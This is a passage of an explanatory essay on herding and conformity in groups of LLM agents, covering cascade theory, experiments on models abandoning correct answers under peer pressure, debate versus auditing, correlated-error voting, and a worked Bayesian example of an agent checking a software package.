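Sgroi also found that agents can choose in pairs, with neither partner seeing the other's choice, without making any agent worse off. This is because the second agent in a sequence is right 67% of the time whether or not it sees the first agent's choice. In the software example, choosing in pairs lowers the chance that the group settles on the wrong choice from 29% to 20%.

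These plans depend on knowing who will choose first. Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, point out that a fixed set of uninformed agents doesn't help if others act before them. They instead divide the group into a few "celebrities" and many "commoners", and each kind of agent sees only the other kind's choices. Most of the first agents to act will be commoners, who have no celebrity choices to see and so rely on their own signals. The first celebrity then sees many independent choices and follows the majority, and later commoners copy the celebrity. Celebrities need no special knowledge. The proof is for very large groups. By its formula, about 17 million agents are enough to guarantee that 90% of choices are right when signals are right two thirds of the time. Simulations by Bahar and colleagues suggest that similar networks also work in much smaller groups.

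A designer can also hide some choices from everyone. In *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (2014), simulated agents searched for a treasure and had a fixed chance of seeing each of another agent's actions. When that chance was above 60%, the agents' actions contained no information about where the treasure was. At 30%, no agent could improve its own results by watching more or less, so a designer would not have had to force these agents to limit their watching.

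### Going against the crowd

Alternatively, agents can see every earlier choice but follow their own evidence for longer than is best for them. In the software example, the third agent sees two adoptions and will be right 71% of the time if it adopts too. If it follows its own test instead, it will be right only 67% of the time, but its choice will show later agents the result. The fourth agent will then be right 76% of the time instead of 71%, and every later agent will do at least as well.

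*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) shows how agents should act to maximise the results of the whole sequence, with later results counting for less. Under a technical condition on the signals, each agent should lean against the more popular option. Agents should still herd eventually, because at some point revealing one more test result is not worth the mistake it would probably require. The more the later agents matter, the stronger the evidence should be before anyone herds. An earlier version of this work, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 2005), had found that even such a group can end up wrong.

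Agents that care only about their own results would need an incentive to behave like this. The best scheme that Smith and colleagues found rewards an agent when the next one copies it. Lukyanov (2025) analyses a simpler scheme, a bonus for taking the less popular action, which also makes agents more likely to go against the majority. If the bonus is so large that an agent opposes the majority whatever its test shows, others learn as little from its choice as they would from blind copying.

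All of this is theory, though the stubborn players in the marble game had a similar effect without any bonus.

### Answering before seeing other answers

An LLM agent can take both roles in Sgroi's plan. It first answers alone, and the software stores that answer before the agent sees what others said and reconsiders. No agent has to go without the others' information, but the process requires an extra call to the model and adds some delay.

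Anyone counting opinions should count the answers that agents stored before seeing each other's, because agreement after that point is much weaker evidence. Showing an agent its own stored answer while it reconsiders may also help, as it did for one Qwen model in Ni and Zou's experiment.

*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents first answer separately. The software then groups the agents that gave the same answer, and only the most confident member of each group joins the discussion. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this took about half as long as ordinary debate and was about as accurate. But agents in ordinary debate also start by answering separately, so the comparison measures the benefit of limiting the discussion and provides little evidence about the benefit of answering separately first.

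The first answers should probably be anonymous as well. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models voted with their peers more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. The software should still privately record which model gave each answer, because it needs that record to identify votes from copies of the same model.

### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

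Visible test results keep a group learning, so agents should publish what they observed. Other agents can also read a test log and disagree about what it means.

A written reason is less reliable than a log. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after simulated peers had answered. One dataset was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct MMLU answer to the peers' wrong one.

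| What the peers did | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| All gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% |
| Also gave a one-line reason for it | 24.9% |
| Also said that they were certain | 18.6% |
| All but one gave the wrong answer, and one gave the right answer | 15.3% |

Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain and slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason, even though their answer was false. Shared reasons are therefore safe only if the reader can check them. The dissenter in the last row helped because it gave the right answer. Hussain and Nielbo also tested a method called Devil's Advocate, which adds a dissenter with a different wrong answer, but its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

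Agents can also record how they reached a choice, such as by running a test or copying agent 4. Suppose ten agents have adopted a package, and their records show that two ran tests that passed and eight copied. The two test results have a combined likelihood ratio of 4. Without the records, an agent that knows the others were watching one another can infer a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 from the ten adoptions.

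Where possible, the software should record which tests an agent ran and which files it opened, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The argument for keeping such records is theoretical and assumes that agents will read them.

### Voting, debating and auditing

Debate makes a group more accurate only if its members correct more mistakes than they introduce. If each agent is right 80% of the time, there are four right answers for every wrong one, so debate improves accuracy only if agents are more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

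Ma and colleagues found that at most 17% of exchanges in debates about school maths problems turned a wrong answer into a right one. The figure is low partly because many of the agents were already right and had nothing to correct. But in another of their tests, agents that saw two other answers for the first time changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of both approaches with small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The "vote" column shows the accuracy of the most common answer when a single model answers several times.

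| Benchmark | One reasoned answer | Vote | Debate, then vote | Debate, then audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.2% | 80.8% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 11.7% | 12.5% | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 46.9% | 51.3% | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| MMLU | 61.6% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Average | 48.6% | 53.2% | 56.3% | 59.9% |

Voting alone added 4.6 points to the average, and debate added another 3.1. All of debate's advantage over voting came from maths, where agents can check each other's steps. On MMLU, debate was slightly worse than voting. Debate also didn't reduce the shared error in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment.

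The last column shows AgentAuditor, which Yang and colleagues designed to replace the final vote. It divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. Another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps before a branch and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side with better support. If many agents make the same mistake, it appears as one branch.

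Across four multi-agent systems, auditing beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average, but by only one or two points on MMLU. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, auditing recovered the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on AMC. Locating the mistake matters, because a model that judged the agents' complete answers did no better on average than a majority vote. Auditing can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, since the tree then has no branch to examine.

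### Weighting the votes

When a group contains five models from one family and one or two from each of several others, the first family has far more votes than independent opinions. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested a remedy using 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. The method first reduces each family's answers to one, then takes a vote across the families.

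On the benchmark VQAv2, the best model was right and the ordinary vote was wrong on 2.5% of the questions. Family voting answered 26% of these correctly. But its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on the 48% of questions where the majority and the best model were right but some other model was wrong. By these figures, family voting is about 0.1 points less accurate overall than the ordinary vote.

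Giving better families more weight turned this into a gain of 0.5 points on VQAv2, but lost 0.6 points on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. The largest family was the best at that task, and two of the families that gained influence were right less than half the time. A more flexible method used questions with known answers to learn which combinations of supporters to trust. It gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points on all three benchmarks. Counting each family once is therefore reasonable only if the families are about equally good.

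A group can also change how many approvals it requires. Suppose three independent reviewers each approve 80% of good code changes and 30% of bad ones, and accepting a bad change does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If rejecting a good change counts as 1 unit of harm, a majority rule causes an average of 0.97 units for each pair of one good and one bad change. Requiring all three to approve lowers this to 0.60. If the reviewers were copies that always voted alike, both rules would cause an average of 1.40 units, more than the 1 unit caused by rejecting everything.

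Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this idea with 28 models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. They estimated the best voting thresholds from half the items and applied them to the other half. Thresholds that accounted for how bad each kind of mistake was, but treated errors as independent, reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for correlated errors increased the reduction to 16%, so most of the benefit came from considering which mistake was worse.

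No threshold can remove a shared error. In Li and Hai's model, even infinitely many voters that are each right 80% of the time would still produce a wrong majority 14% of the time, at a correlation typical of models from different families. Three votes from one model were barely better than a single vote. Li and Hai measure correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, so their correlations aren't comparable with the error correlations in the effective-number formula.

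This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, where repeated answers from one model helped considerably. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' models worked through problems in steps and made different mistakes each time, while Li and Hai's models only approved or rejected.

### Making models harder to sway

Prompts that help a model resist wrong peers can also make it ignore right ones, as in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects for six methods. They define resistance as the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers all give the right one.

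Five of the methods changed the prompt and required an immediate answer. Each one that clearly raised resistance also clearly lowered receptivity. Plotted against each other, the averages fell close to a downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. The strongest existing method, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo tried to avoid this trade-off with a prompt telling models to change their answer only for a reason they could name, but it still lowered receptivity by 10.7 points while raising resistance by 4.9.

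By these figures, Reflection makes a model more accurate only if cases where the model is right and its peers are unanimously wrong are nearly twice as common as cases where the model is wrong and its peers are unanimously right. With competent peers, the second kind of case is usually more common. Even if the peers were all copies of one another and no more accurate than the model, the two kinds would only be equally common.

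Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to the model having only two things to go on, its own answer and the peers' claim. An instruction can make the model favour one or the other but gives it no information about which is right. To improve on both measures, the model needs another source of evidence. The sixth method was meant to supply one by asking the model to work through the question before answering.

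| Type of question | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects where the answer can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reasoning helped on both measures only where the models could usually reason their way to the right answer. SimpleQA questions offer nothing to work out, and on GPQA the models were right 37% of the time when answering alone, so their reasoning was often wrong. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the pattern, which could have biased the result, but someone who knew only the criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

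They advise having agents work out the answer before seeing their peers' answers, wherever the task allows it. They expect looking up a fact or running a program to help in more cases, because the result doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

The same trade-off can arise in training. A model trained only on examples where its peers are wrong can score well by ignoring them. Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on cases where the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it had to use the evidence.

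### A procedure for a single agent

An agent usually can't redesign the group it works in, but it can be careful about what it infers from the others:

1. Form an estimate before looking at what the others chose, and store it.
2. Ask how often the others would act this way if the claim were true, and how often if it were false.
3. Group the others by source, putting followers with whoever they followed and copies with one another.
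4. Update the odds once for each source.
5. If the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of a check, check something that doesn't depend on the others.
6. Act, and record what was checked and what was copied.

Experiments support the first step, since models give up many right answers after seeing wrong ones. They also support grouping copies in the third step. Hussain and Nielbo's experiment supports independent checking, at least for questions a model can work out. The rest is based on theory. Bayes' rule justifies the second and fourth steps, although the probabilities may be guesses, and the cascade model justifies the treatment of followers and the final record. No experiment has tested the six steps together.

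The agent that needs a package to read spreadsheets estimates from the documentation that its preferred package has a 10% chance of being faulty, or odds of 1 to 9. It then finds that 12 other agents on the project have needed to read spreadsheets, and all of them used a rival package. The rival is better known, so the agent guesses that others would choose it 60% of the time even if the preferred package were sound, and 90% of the time if it were faulty. Each agent's choice of the rival therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a fault.

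If the agent applied that ratio 12 times, it would conclude that the package was 94% likely to be faulty. But the project's log shows that nine of the 12 reused the first agent's code. The other two chose for themselves, and one of them runs the same model as the first agent. The agent therefore counts only two sources and multiplies the odds by 1.5 twice, which gives 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Different models also share errors, so even 20% may be slightly too high.

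A faulty package would cost $100, so using it untested would cost $20 on average. Testing it on the project's own spreadsheets costs $2, so the agent runs the test. A sound package would pass 95% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. The package passes, which lowers the chance of a fault to about 2.6%, and the agent uses it. It logs which spreadsheets it tried, the results, and that it didn't copy its choice from anyone. The next agent that needs to read a spreadsheet will find 12 uses of the rival package and one test result.
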